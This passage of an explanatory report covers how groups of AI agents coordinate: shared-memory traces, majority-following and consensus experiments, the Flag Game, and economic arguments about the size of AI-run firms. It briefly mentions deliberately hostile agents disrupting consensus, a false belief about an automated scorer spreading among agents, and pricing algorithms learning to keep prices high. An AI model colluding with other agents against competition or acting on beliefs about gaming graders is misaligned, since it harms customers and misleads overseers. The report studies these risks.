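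*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents coordinate in this way without being told about each other. Four agents worked on short arithmetic problems, and each had access to a store for intermediate results that looked private but was shared. Two of them each had half of the same problem. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 (34) and the other those of 659838 (39). Both then had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, though neither knew the other's number.

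The researchers built the test twice, independently. With a shared store, both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. They never both did when each agent had its own store. Checking the store a second time mattered just as much. Agents running GPT-6 Astra read another agent's entry in all 50 runs when told to "check your workspace again before submitting", but in only one run without that instruction.

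Traces can also mislead. In the run described above, the two remaining agents saved different answers under the same name, so the later answer overwrote the earlier one. The first agent noticed that the stored number was wrong and submitted its own result. On a longer task, an agent might not be able to tell that a stored result is wrong.

In the SwarmWorld experiment, Pal, Wang and Buehler at MIT studied traces on a larger scale. The Vietnamese news site Soha describes a simulated landscape in which 200 identical agents collected materials, built devices and programmed them to protect the environment against drought, pollution and storms. The devices stayed in place, so later agents could inspect them and copy their programs. For example, one agent built a device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35, and another copied its program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and compared the two.

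The experiment had four conditions:

- Agents could talk, teach, trade and edit one another's programs.
- They could not communicate but could still see and copy devices.
- They could not copy programs either, and noticed only physical changes such as a new machine or a shrinking supply of materials.
- A hundred agents each worked in a separate world, and the researchers took the best result on each measure.

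The agents then left, and the devices had to withstand a series of disasters without repairs. Soha reports an average score of 0.0446 for the shared world with only physical traces, about 25% higher than the 0.0356 for separate worlds. Part of this difference may come from the number of builders, because the shared world had devices from many agents, while each separate world had devices from only one.

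Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), a summary by a technology research institute, adds that agents took on different roles, such as explorer, builder and caretaker, and that most copying began when an agent saw a device rather than in conversation. Separate agents remained competitive at producing the single best device, but agents in the shared world were better at building a broad set of devices that could withstand disasters. This is better evidence of reach than of capability.

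Agents building software can coordinate through a shared board and still have their work checked centrally. In *Instant Software Factories* (2026), agents post problems they find on the board, other agents propose fixes, and reviewers decide which fixes to merge. The review is there because errors can spread through a team without central verification. A manager agent also uses the board to assign tasks and set priorities, so the system isn't fully self-organised.

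### Which structure suits which task

How much agents can do at once depends on how many parts of the task affect one another. Ilin and Richtárik (2026) make this precise in *Local Work, Global Progress* for a team in which each agent controls one part of a shared solution. In every round, each agent proposes a change to its own part while the other parts stay fixed. A coordinator checks each proposal against the whole solution and decides which to accept.

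The coordinator gives each agent a colour, so that agents whose parts affect one another never share a colour. Changes from agents of the same colour are then safe to combine, and their improvements add up. With *κ* colours, the coordinator can accept the changes from the best colour and keep at least 1/*κ* of the total improvement. Suppose twelve agents each find an improvement worth one point. If their parts are independent, one colour is enough and the team gains all twelve points. If the team needs three colours, it gains at least four points. If every part affects every other, the team needs twelve colours and the coordinator can safely accept only one change per round.

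Ilin and Richtárik tested this approach on planning routes for robots that could collide. Three agents found a collision-free plan in every run when they received information about collisions with the other agents' robots, but rarely found one without it. On a larger task, six agents finished about twice as fast as one, and accepting any combination of changes that passed a joint check cut the search time by about another 30%. A central check can therefore save a lot of discussion if the whole solution is easy to test.

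An orchestrator suits a task that it can divide at the start and whose results fit into short reports. Moonshot's search for leading creators in 100 categories of YouTube video is a good example. Similarly, according to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI's documentation recommends extra agents for separate pieces of work and warns against them when all the agents would often have to change the same data.

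A tree makes sense when there are too many reports for one orchestrator and the work divides into groups of tasks that depend mostly on one another. A badly drawn boundary between groups makes coordination harder, because agents on either side have to communicate through several managers.

Self-organisation is most useful when nobody can list the sub-tasks in advance, agents can see what others have done, and tests show quickly whether a change works. Rebuilding pandoc met all these conditions, since agents discovered what the program did by running it. In Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiment, teams that chose their own work did worse than teams with assigned work, but the complete list of 20 functions was known from the start, so assigning them was easy. It is still unknown whether self-organisation is better than a tree for a thousand agents, because Zhan and colleagues did not run a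 tree of the same size for comparison.

No structure helps much when the next improvement requires changing several parts at once. Ilin and Richtárik give the example of two modules whose shared interface can change only if both modules change together. An agent that controls only one module can't improve anything alone, so the coordinator rejects each of its proposals. A manager can give both modules to one agent, which solves the problem but leaves less work to share. Avalon's leads may have built so much themselves for a similar reason. Once one agent had written the core of a program, the others had something stable to extend.

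## How large can a group be and still agree on the right answer?

Agents that work without a manager have to settle some questions among themselves. Some of these have no right answer. For example, a team can write dates with the day first or the year first, as long as everyone does the same. Other questions do have a right answer, such as which of two functions makes a program crash. If every agent blames the wrong function, the group agrees but the program still crashes. Agreement and correctness therefore need separate tests, and group size affects them differently.

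### Agreement on an arbitrary choice

*AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, Science Advances, 2026) measures how large a group can be and still settle on one of two meaningless options. In the procedure described in the preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), half of the agents start with the option "k" and half with "z". The software picks one agent at random, shows it the current choices of all the others and asks it to choose an option. Agents remember nothing from earlier turns and don't see their own last choice. The software also keeps swapping the two labels at random, so a slight bias toward one letter can't decide the outcome.

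With 50 agents and about ten turns each, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed unanimously in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

Let *m* be the lead of one option, meaning the share of agents who support it minus the share who support the other. It is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. The probability that an agent chooses this option is close to

*P*(*m*) = (1 + tanh(*βm*)) / 2

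where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call *β* the majority force. At *β* = 0, agents choose as if by tossing a coin. If 60 out of 100 agents support an option, another agent joins them 60% of the time at *β* = 1 and 77% of the time at *β* = 3. The formula fits nine of the ten models well. The exception is GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities.

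Physicists use the same formula for a simple magnet. Each atom points up or down and tends to line up with the others, while heat makes it flip at random. A high majority force corresponds to a cold magnet. A lasting majority forms only when *β* is above 1, and even then a few agents may disagree with it at any moment.

Size matters because of those few agents. In a nearly unanimous group of *N* agents, each disagrees with the majority with a probability of about e^(−2*β*), so about *N* × e^(−2*β*) of them disagree at any time. This number equals one when *β* = ½ ln *N*, the threshold De Marzo and colleagues derive. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. A group with *β* above the threshold soon reaches full agreement, but below it the expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the group. At *β* = 2, about 2% of the agents disagree with the majority. If they do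 so independently, the chance that all of them agree at a given moment is 81% for 10 agents, 12% for 100 and about one in two billion for 1,000.

A larger group therefore needs a stronger majority force, but in most models the force weakens as the group grows. The critical size is the size at which the force falls below the threshold.

| Model | Estimated critical size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
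| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | none found up to 1,000 |

These versions all date from 2024, so we can infer little from them about the limits of the models companies use now. More capable models generally had larger critical sizes, but GPT-4o is slightly newer than GPT-4 Turbo and has a much smaller one. There is also little evidence for the largest groups, since De Marzo and colleagues timed GPT-4 Turbo with 1,000 agents only once.

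The critical size also depends on requiring unanimity. If *β* stayed at 2, about 98% of the agents would settle on the same option however large the group became. That would be enough for choosing a team name, but a program could still break if twenty agents out of a thousand used the wrong date format.

### The comparison with Dunbar's number

In 1992, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar linked the size of primate groups to the relative size of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain. Estimates of the size of informal human groups range from about 150 to 300 people. De Marzo and colleagues take 200 as the human figure and conclude that the best models can coordinate in larger groups than people can.

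The comparison is weak because Dunbar's number describes how many personal relationships someone can maintain, and the agents have none. They have random names and no memory, and the software gives each of them a complete list of everyone's current choice, which people in a village don't get. A fair test would show the same list to a thousand people, who might well become unanimous too. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compares models with people on one task, in which the group members' guesses have to add up to a hidden number. But its largest groups had 17 members, too few to test a limit of 200.

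The agents also have no instruction to agree. Either option is a valid reply, so a model with a weak majority force hasn't failed at its task. A developer who wanted agreement could add a rule such as "choose the option that comes first in the alphabet", and capable models should then agree in groups of almost any size. De Marzo and colleagues point out that people also exceeded their informal limit by building institutions. The critical size is best read as a limit on groups without a rule or a leader.

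### Agreement when some members are faulty

Agents told to agree do not always manage to. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50, which had to be one of the numbers they started with. In every round, each agent proposed a number, gave a reason and voted on whether to stop. Although all the agents were cooperative, only 41.6% of the 600 runs succeeded. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16, mostly because groups reached the 50-round limit.

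These were small models, and the larger one did much better (67.4% for Qwen3-14B against 15.8% for Qwen3-8B). Qwen3-14B's success rate fell from 75.4% to 59.1% when the instructions mentioned that some agents might be malicious, although none were. A few lines of ordinary code could have solved the task at once by picking the smallest starting number.

Computer scientists have long studied which procedures can guarantee agreement even if some members misbehave. The classic paper is Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). In it, generals surround a city and communicate only by messenger, and some may be traitors who tell different colleagues different things. The loyal generals must all follow the same plan, and if their commander is loyal, they must follow the commander's plan. With unsigned messages, a group with *f* traitors needs at least 3*f* + 1 members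 to guarantee this.

Lecture notes from Imperial College London show why three generals can't be sure of agreeing if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders lieutenant A to attack, but lieutenant B tells A that the commander's order was to retreat. A can't tell whether B is lying or the commander gave two different orders. A has to attack in case B is lying. But if the commander is the traitor, B follows the same reasoning and retreats, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things. With a third lieutenant, they can compare all three orders and follow the majority.

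By this rule, 100 agents can tolerate 33 faulty ones, and 1,000 can tolerate 333. Size alone therefore doesn't prevent agreement, but tolerating more faulty agents can take more rounds of messages. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) cites a proof that exact agreement with up to *f* faulty agents needs at least *f* + 1 rounds in the worst case, so tolerating 333 needs at least 334. Signatures that nobody can forge remove the one-third limit, because A can then ask to see the signed order B received. A shared log helps in a similar way if every agent sees the same entries.

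These results assume that messages arrive within a known time. In 1985, Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that without such a limit, no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement if even one member may crash. The others can't tell a crashed member from a slow one. If they wait for it, they may wait forever, and if they go ahead, they may decide differently from a member who did receive its message. Groups can still reach agreement in practice, and engineers get around the theorem with deadlines or with procedures that make random choices. An agent that has been silent for ten minutes may be thinking, waiting for a tool or crashed, so a collective needs a rule for when to continue without it.

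The theory also covers agents that make honest mistakes, such as misreading a file and passing on a wrong number, because a "faulty" member can behave in any way. But the guarantee holds only while fewer than a third of the members are faulty, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a single misleading document could put a group over that limit. The limit also assumes that faulty members act in the most damaging way possible. Honest mistakes rarely do that much damage, so a group may agree even when the theory can't guarantee it.

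Anand and Pappas tested the agents and the theory with 15 cooperative copies of a small Llama model and a varying number of hostile ones. In theory, a suitable procedure can guarantee agreement with six hostile agents, but the agents reached it in none of 30 runs. Anand and Pappas then added a filter that removed the highest and lowest proposals before the cooperative agents saw them, and agreement rose to nearly 100%. It stayed high even with more hostile agents than the theory allows, because those agents proposed extreme numbers, which the filter removed. The filter might not have removed less extreme proposals from hostile agents.

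The filter helped even when no agent was hostile, raising agreement from 60% to 100% in tests of ten runs. For decisions like this, it seems better to have ordinary software run the procedure and use the models only to make proposals.

However, no such procedure guarantees the right answer. If all the loyal members start with the same wrong answer, a correct procedure has to choose it. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) adds that a group voting on one leader's proposal can accept a poor answer even when another member has a better one. In its design, separate agents score the answers.

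### The Flag Game

In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) ask a group of AI agents to name the country a flag belongs to. The flag is one of 28, and each agent sees only a random piece that covers a sixteenth of it. In the pairwise version, one agent at a time tells another its guess and a one-sentence reason, and each agent remembers up to eight messages.

In groups of GPT-4o agents, the average share that ended with the right country was highest with 16 agents and lower in larger groups. Small and large groups also failed in different ways.

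| Agents | Agreed on the right country | Agreed on a wrong country | Split into rival camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

The ranges reflect different definitions of agreement (from 75% to 100% of the agents) and of a rival camp. Under every definition, large groups almost never agree on a wrong answer, but they often split. The peak at 16 agents is less certain, because the fall in right agreement between 16 and 128 agents amounts to only about five of the roughly 40 runs at each size.

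Pavlova and Tanaka attribute the splits to differences in what the agents see. Some pieces of the flag identify the right country, some suggest a rival, and the rest are inconclusive. If 30% of the pieces point to the right country and 15% to a rival, roughly as their model assumes, a group of four agents has a 76% chance of including at least one with clear evidence for the right country and a 48% chance of including at least one with clear evidence for the rival. With 16 agents, the chances are 99.7% and 93%, and with 64, both are practically 100%. Agents with clear evidence keep their answer and go on persuading the undecided, so a large group usually contains two camps that can't persuade each other.

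In one example, the hidden flag was France's. A group of four agents had too little clear evidence, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru. Peru's flag is red and white, so an agent that sees blue can rule it out, but one that sees only red can't.

This model explains the splits better than it explains the peak. With fixed shares of good and misleading evidence, the average accuracy it predicts doesn't fall as the group grows. Pavlova and Tanaka get a peak, at 32 agents, only when they put in the share of misleading evidence measured in each run. The agents' short memory may also contribute. In a group of eight, an agent can remember a message from every colleague, but in a group of 128 it can remember messages from at most eight of the other 127.

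Good evidence also had less effect in larger groups. When Pavlova and Tanaka gave an eighth of the agents a piece that clearly identified Germany's flag, the share of right answers rose by 40 percentage points in groups of 8 but by only about 17 in groups of 128.

The best way to communicate depended on the model. GPT-4o did better than GPT-5.4 in groups of eight where agents talked in pairs, but GPT-5.4 did better when every agent could see every guess. In a third version, a manager who saw no part of the flag had to decide from eight observers' reports. With the same observers, GPT-5.4 was right 57% of the time as manager and GPT-4o about 48%.

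When all guesses were public, the best groups mixed the two models. Alone, the models named the right country about equally often but made different mistakes. GPT-4o's wrong guesses usually fitted the piece it saw, while GPT-5.4 more often named a country that the piece ruled out.

NTT Research's press release *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* (2026) also stresses human guidance of the agents. In the paper, this guidance seems to be one line in the instructions about how much to trust others, and no person steps in during a run. When guesses were public, changing that line from "rely mostly on your own evidence" towards strong trust in others raised the share of right answers from 54% to 81%. When agents talked in pairs, fairly strong trust worked best, and even stronger trust spread mistakes and made the result worse.

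### Conformity as a help and a danger

Most agents in the Flag Game saw too little to decide alone, so they had good reason to listen to the others. Conformity can also settle arbitrary choices without a leader or discussion. But it can keep a group on an option that its members would otherwise reject.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment on arbitrary choices with nine mostly newer models and 100 pairs of meaningful options, such as cats or dogs and globalism or nationalism. They added a preference *h* to the formula:

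*P*(*m*) = (1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))) / 2

A group that starts evenly split usually moves to the option its members prefer, but it may stay with the other option if that one starts with a large majority. According to the formula, at *β* = 2 a group can stay with one option even if its members would choose the other up to 74% of the time when their peers are evenly split. At *β* = 3.5, about the force that a thousand agents need for unanimity, the figure is 97%. A stronger majority force therefore lets larger groups agree, but also makes it harder for them to abandon a wrong option that starts with a large majority.

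For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck in this way, and for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini about 30% did. Agents that never change their position can also push a group to the other option, and the group may stay there after those agents leave.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a departure from what the group would choose after an even start, which isn't necessarily an error. The models also did little or no reasoning before replying, and the agents saw a list of positions without arguments. In the earlier study, De Marzo and colleagues described their set-up as idealised and called for research on groups with incentives, unequal information and more varied members. The Flag Game gives agents unequal information. In that game, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 usually kept their answer when their own piece of the flag settled the question.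 Claude Haiku 4.5 often gave up the right answer as contrary messages accumulated.

The size of a group can change which option it prefers. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied groups that had to settle on one of two words. According to *More different when AI agents work together study suggests*, from City St George's, larger groups were more predictable for every model and pair of words because chance mattered less. The size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand. With one pair, single Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more settled on the other. A developer who tests only single agents or very small groups could miss such a reversal.

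Pavlova and Tanaka consider a split less dangerous than agreement on a false belief, such as the one about an automated scorer that spread among OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face affair. In a split group, some members still hold the right answer. If 60 agents say the flag is France's and 40 say it is Peru's, whoever runs them knows that the answer needs checking.

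## Could AI organisations grow larger than human ones?

A company settles most disagreements by giving somebody the authority to decide. This lets it grow much larger than an informal group, though not indefinitely. Canbäck noted in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, the summary of a 2002 doctoral thesis, that no business in the United States then had more than a million employees or more than ten levels of hierarchy. Walmart has since passed two million employees worldwide, so a million wasn't a fixed limit. Still, even the largest companies buy a great deal that they could in principle make themselves.

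### Why companies stop growing

*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) argues that companies exist because using a market has costs. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for every exchange. An employer instead makes one contract, in which the employee agrees to follow directions within limits, so the tasks don't have to be specified in advance.

Coase then asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything. His main answer was that as a firm grows, its managers have more to organise and make more mistakes about where people and materials would be most useful. The firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

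Suppose organising the *n*th transaction inside a firm costs *n* cents, and any transaction on the market costs $10. The firm organises 1,000 transactions itself and buys the rest. If AI cuts the internal cost to a tenth, the firm grows to 10,000 transactions. But if AI also cuts the market cost to a tenth, the firm stays at 1,000. Coase wrote in a footnote about the telephone that most inventions change both costs, and that whether firms grow or shrink depends on which falls more.

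Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued against central planning of a whole economy, but his reasons also apply to a head office. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamer is about to sail half empty. Statistics can't convey this to a central planner, because they lump together things that differ in ways that matter for the decision. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot have to decide, and that they can learn the little they need to know about everyone else from prices. If a source of tin disappears, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why.

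Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, put a number on what a hierarchy loses. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, quote his definition of control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If this fraction is the same at every level, an organisation with *n* levels keeps

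*A* = *a*ⁿ⁻¹

of the top manager's intention by the time it reaches the workers. If each level keeps 90% of the intention above it, three steps down keep 73%, and six keep 53%.

With ten subordinates per manager, three steps reach 1,000 workers and six reach a million. The million still produce far more in total, but control loss makes each worker contribute less as the organisation grows, until the contribution no longer covers the wage. If a worker who carried out the top manager's intentions perfectly would produce $150 for every $100 in wages, then, leaving aside the managers' own pay, the most profitable size depends heavily on *a*.

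| Share kept at each step | Most profitable number of steps | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 7 | 10 million |
| 99% | 40 | 10⁴⁰ |

Nobody could employ 10⁴⁰ workers, so at 99% something other than control loss would limit an organisation's size. AI wouldn't need to make communication perfect to remove this barrier.

Managers who can supervise more subordinates also help. If each manager has 100 subordinates, a million workers are only three steps from the top, and 73% of the intention reaches them instead of 53%. But a manager with 100 subordinates has less time for each, so the share kept at each step may fall.

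Williamson gave two reasons for the loss. First, messages change as people retell them. In one of the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments, 18 people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous drawing, and the last drawing was a recognisable cat. Second, the person at the top has limited attention, so they take in less detail about each part as the organisation grows. Williamson held that both problems would occur even if all subordinates shared their superior's aims.

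Economists have disputed the model. Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that hierarchy sets no limit on size if employees can't tell when someone is checking their work. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this and argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, because part of every message gets lost.

The assumption that errors multiply as orders are passed down fits spoken orders better than it fits AI agents. An agent six levels down can read the top agent's original instruction. It may still misread the instruction, since even formal texts leave room for interpretation, but errors don't have to multiply over six retellings. The top agent's limited attention is harder to avoid.

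### The argument for much larger organisations

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do practically any intellectual work a person can. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) argues that it would change the balance between the advantages and costs of company size. He explains that many industries already favour large companies, for instance because a bigger company can spread its fixed costs over more sales, but that companies' growth is limited by the cost of coordinating people, which grows faster than their number.

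Much of that cost comes from conflicting interests. Employees may hide bad news, compete for promotion or work less when nobody is watching, so the company has to pay for supervision. If all the workers are copies of an AI that wants what the chief executive wants, they can ask one another for information and expect honest answers. Dai concluded that such companies could grow much bigger, and saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run an entire economy.

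One of his examples is a merger of monopolies in different industries. Suppose a mine is the only seller of a metal and a factory is the only maker of a product that needs it. The metal for each product costs $20 to mine, the factory has no other costs, and customers buy 100 − *P* products at a price of *P* dollars. If the two are separate companies, the mine charges $60 for the metal and the factory charges $80 for the product, so customers buy 20. If they merge, the most profitable price is $60, customers buy 40, and the combined profit rises from $1,200 to $1,600. Human companies can gain this way too, but the costs of running a larger company may use up the extra profit.

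Nick Bostrom had made a similar point in *Superintelligence*. He wrote that an AI's parts need not have preferences of their own, so the AI could avoid many of the conflicts that make large human organisations inefficient.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel added further advantages in an essay on companies in which AIs do all the work, including the management. He gave himself only a 25% chance of being roughly right. The main advantages in Patel (2025), *What fully automated firms will look like*, are these:

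- A company could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together, as often as it liked. Hiring and training would no longer hold it back.
- Copies of the chief executive could replace all the middle managers. In Patel's example, copies of an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, set the strategy for every product and review every change to the code.
- A central AI could learn from everything the copies had seen and pass the combined knowledge on to new copies. A human chief executive gets only filtered reports.
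- A successful company could reproduce itself, including its habits and expertise, so good forms of organisation would spread faster.

Copying is the most certain of these advantages, because developers already do it. *AGIs as collectives* points out that even someone who trains a single AGI has strong reasons to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learn.

Patel says another copy of an agent costs pennies, but that leaves out most of the cost of running it. Willison estimates that the Navier–Stokes proof cost about $6.5 million, which works out to at least $7 per agent-hour. A million such agents working all year would cost about $65 billion. Prices may fall a long way, but a company would still have to decide how many copies were worth running.

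### Exchanging internal states

An agent normally turns its thinking into text before another agent can use it. Some writers expect AIs to skip this step and send one another activations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. Patel expects this to end nearly all misunderstanding between copies.

The online post *Mindmeld* compares human speech, which carries about 39 bits per second, with the best fibre-optic cables, which carry up to 10 trillion. The post calls the second figure a wild overestimate for AI communication, because the receiver also has to process what arrives, plausibly at megabits per second. Even one million bits per second would be about 26,000 times as fast as speech.

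Text leaves out a great deal of a model's internal state. A token from a vocabulary of 130,000 carries at most 17 bits. If the internal state behind it consists of 8,000 numbers of 16 bits each, that state takes up 128,000 bits, about 7,500 times as many. But this ratio only compares capacity, and many of those bits may be useless to the receiver. The numbers also have the same meaning only for copies of the same model, or for models trained to use one another's internal states.

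Better transmission also doesn't enlarge the receiver's context window. If ten agents have each read 200,000 tokens of different material, they have read two million tokens in total, twice what a context window of one million can hold, so someone still has to select or compress the material. Patel suggests in a note that companies might therefore want to keep communicating in discrete tokens, because having to be brief forces a sender to work out what matters. The tokens wouldn't have to be words in a human language.

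Sending internal states could therefore raise the share of an intention that survives each step in Williamson's model. It would help much less with the limit on how much one agent at the top can take in.

### What shared goals leave unsolved

Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, found Dai's argument compelling for AGI that reliably does what its owner intends, but he questioned how much of the difficulty of coordination comes from conflicting interests. In his experience of large companies, the problem was that the company's plan was too large and complicated to understand easily, not that he wanted something different from the company. Communicating such a plan could take a lot of effort even if the workers were perfectly loyal.

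Dai replied that these costs needn't stop a company from growing. It could adopt what the economist Robin Hanson calls the "divisions" model, in which each division works like a separate company and the chief executive steps in only on the rare occasions when coordinating them would bring gains. Shah came to agree that conflicting interests were probably the larger problem. Dai remained somewhat uncertain, because Hanson had remarked that even people with identical values can coordinate poorly.

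The agents in the Avalon companies of Zarov and colleagues were copies of one model with a shared reward, yet they spent up to 30% of their working time on coordination. This is some evidence that coordination takes a lot of time even when agents share goals, as Shah suspected. The share of time rose only slowly between four specialists and eight, so coordination might not stop a company from growing, but a company of nine agents is too small to tell.

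Dai's divisions show that a larger owner need not be less efficient than several smaller ones. But if a thousand divisions hardly communicate, they resemble a thousand companies with the same shareholder, and the group of agents that work together has not grown even though the owner has.

It is also doubtful that copies will want the same things in practice. An agent told to cut costs and a copy told to add features may work against each other despite having the same parameters. Cursor's planning agents blocked one another with competing edits even though their underlying interests did not differ. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that recent work has also challenged the idea that language models have stable preferences that developers can steer. Dai's argument depends on solving that problem first.

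Attention remains scarce too. In Patel's example, a chief executive who spent one minute on each of a company's 200,000 employees would need 139 days, working around the clock. An AI that worked a hundred times as fast would need 33 hours, by which time much of what it had learned about the first employees would be out of date. Patel's solution is to run more copies of the leader. Each copy then sees only part of the company, so the copies have to combine what they know, which causes the same delays as in Radner's hierarchies.

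A company managed by copies of one mind would also share that mind's blind spots. If 30,000 different managers consider a bad policy, some of them will probably notice the problem. If the managers are all copies, it is much less likely that any of them will notice, because their errors are correlated, and they may all approve the policy for the same reason.

Growth can also remove outside checks that reveal mistakes. Shah worried that divisions of one huge company would no longer compete with other firms, so nobody could see which methods succeeded. Dai answered that each division could keep its own accounts, and the owner could close it if it lost money. He admitted that judging how much a loss-making division helps the others might be tricky. Shah agreed about the accounts but still thought each division might become the only supplier in its field, leaving the owner with nothing to compare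 it with.

Patel has a similar worry. Following the essayist Gwern Branwen, he argues that a company's internal planning needs to be tested by profits and losses in a real market, which is a slower but unbiased test. So although he expects companies to become much larger, he doesn't think it's inevitable that one will take over the whole economy. He also expects the conflict between owners and managers to get worse, because the AI running a company would know almost everything about it, while the shareholders would know as little as they do now.

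Hayek's argument only partly supports either side. He wrote that even a single mind with all the data would need something like prices, meaning a number for each scarce resource that sums up how valuable it is in other uses. A giant company could calculate such numbers for the tin and computing time it owns. But Hayek also stressed that only individuals know how much their aims matter to them, so the company could not learn what its customers want from its own copies, however honest they were with each other.

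### Markets of specialised agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a "patchwork AGI", in which general intelligence first appears in a network of agents, none of which is general on its own. For example, a network could write a financial report even if no single agent in it could. One agent could hire a second to search the news, a third to extract figures from company filings and a fourth to analyse the trend.

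The economic argument is that the most capable model costs too much for most tasks. If it costs ten cents to read an invoice with that model and one cent with a small specialised model that works equally well, a company with a million invoices saves $90,000 by using the small one. This is a good argument against using one model for everything, but it doesn't show that the models will have different owners. One company could own hundreds of specialised models and assign each task to the cheapest suitable one.

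Shah's objection is more relevant to ownership. He noted that separate AI services, each trained for its own task, would probably have conflicting interests, so the savings Dai described wouldn't apply to them. Dai agreed, and saw this as a reason to expect competition to replace such services with copies of one AGI, which could specialise and still share the same goals. That depends on whether specialised training changes the copies' goals.

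Two papers from 2026 use Coase's theory to predict smaller companies. *Going Headless?* (2026) considers firms that sell a complete AI product for one profession, such as law or accounting. Customers used to buy these products because connecting parts from several suppliers was too much trouble. Agents can now connect many of those parts cheaply, so customers will pay a premium only for the parts that are still hard to connect. *The Headless Firm* (2026) also predicts that the efficient company will shrink, but unevenly, if agents make it cheaper to find prices and to negotiate and enforce contracts. Moving a company's central records to another supplier can be expensive, and some work has to stay together for oversight.

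Agents may not represent their owners accurately enough for markets to work this well. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang (2025) in which people look for a partner through AI copies of themselves that can search an unlimited population. When a good match depends on many characteristics, even small errors in the copies leave people worse off than if they had met just two candidates in person. Choosing a business partner is therefore much harder for an agent than buying tin, where it has to get only a few things right, such as the price and the quality.

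A market of agents could also behave like one company. In experiments that Hadfield and Koh review, independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Counting companies would then overstate how much competition remained.

Tomašev and colleagues expect markets and large organisations to coexist, with some agents forming fully automated firms and others trading. They agree that copies have advantages over people, including fast communication and fewer conflicts. In their view, a coordinating agent could in principle deal with every member directly, without many levels of management. But it may not have time to understand each member's work.

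### What experiments could settle now

The theories make different predictions about size, and small experiments could test parts of them.

| Theory | Predicted size | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Coase | Companies grow if internal costs fall more than market costs, and shrink if the reverse happens | Compare the total cost of a job done by one owner's agents and by agents from several suppliers |
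| Williamson | The best size rises steeply with the share of intention each level keeps | Count how many of 100 checkable requirements survive each handover |
| Dai | Organisations grow far beyond today's companies, possibly to a whole economy | Give copies either shared or separate rewards and compare the time they spend on coordination |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Capability grows with the network, whether or not anybody owns all of it | Look for kinds of task that a network solves routinely and no member can solve alone |

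The test of Williamson's model would be the easiest to run, because it needs only a chain of seven agents, each rewriting the instructions for the next. If the original instructions contain 100 requirements, and 90 survive the first handover and 53 survive the sixth, the losses compound as he assumed. Repeating the test with every agent able to see the original instructions would show how much of the loss comes from retelling. If close to 99% of the requirements survived each handover, that would suggest that other factors matter more for the size of AI organisations.

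To test Dai's argument, developers would have to vary the rewards and keep everything else the same, including the number of tokens. If agents with separate rewards spent barely more time on coordination than agents with a shared one, conflicting interests would matter less than he thinks, at least among copies of the same model. The experiment would be more convincing with hundreds of agents, since he expects the savings to grow with the size of the group.

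Tomašev and colleagues also propose watching how agents in a network connect. A stable cluster that exchanges far more information than its surroundings could be a sign that an organisation is forming inside a market, even if its members belong to different companies.

Patel's merged leader is harder to test because he is describing AI that can do nearly any human job. A smaller test would train one model on the work records of many copies and compare it with a copy that lacks this training and reads only their summaries. The best evidence so far about an economy under one AGI is historical. Dai himself recalled that many Western intellectuals once expected Soviet planning to outperform markets, and called this a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future.

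## Can a growing collective be kept under control?

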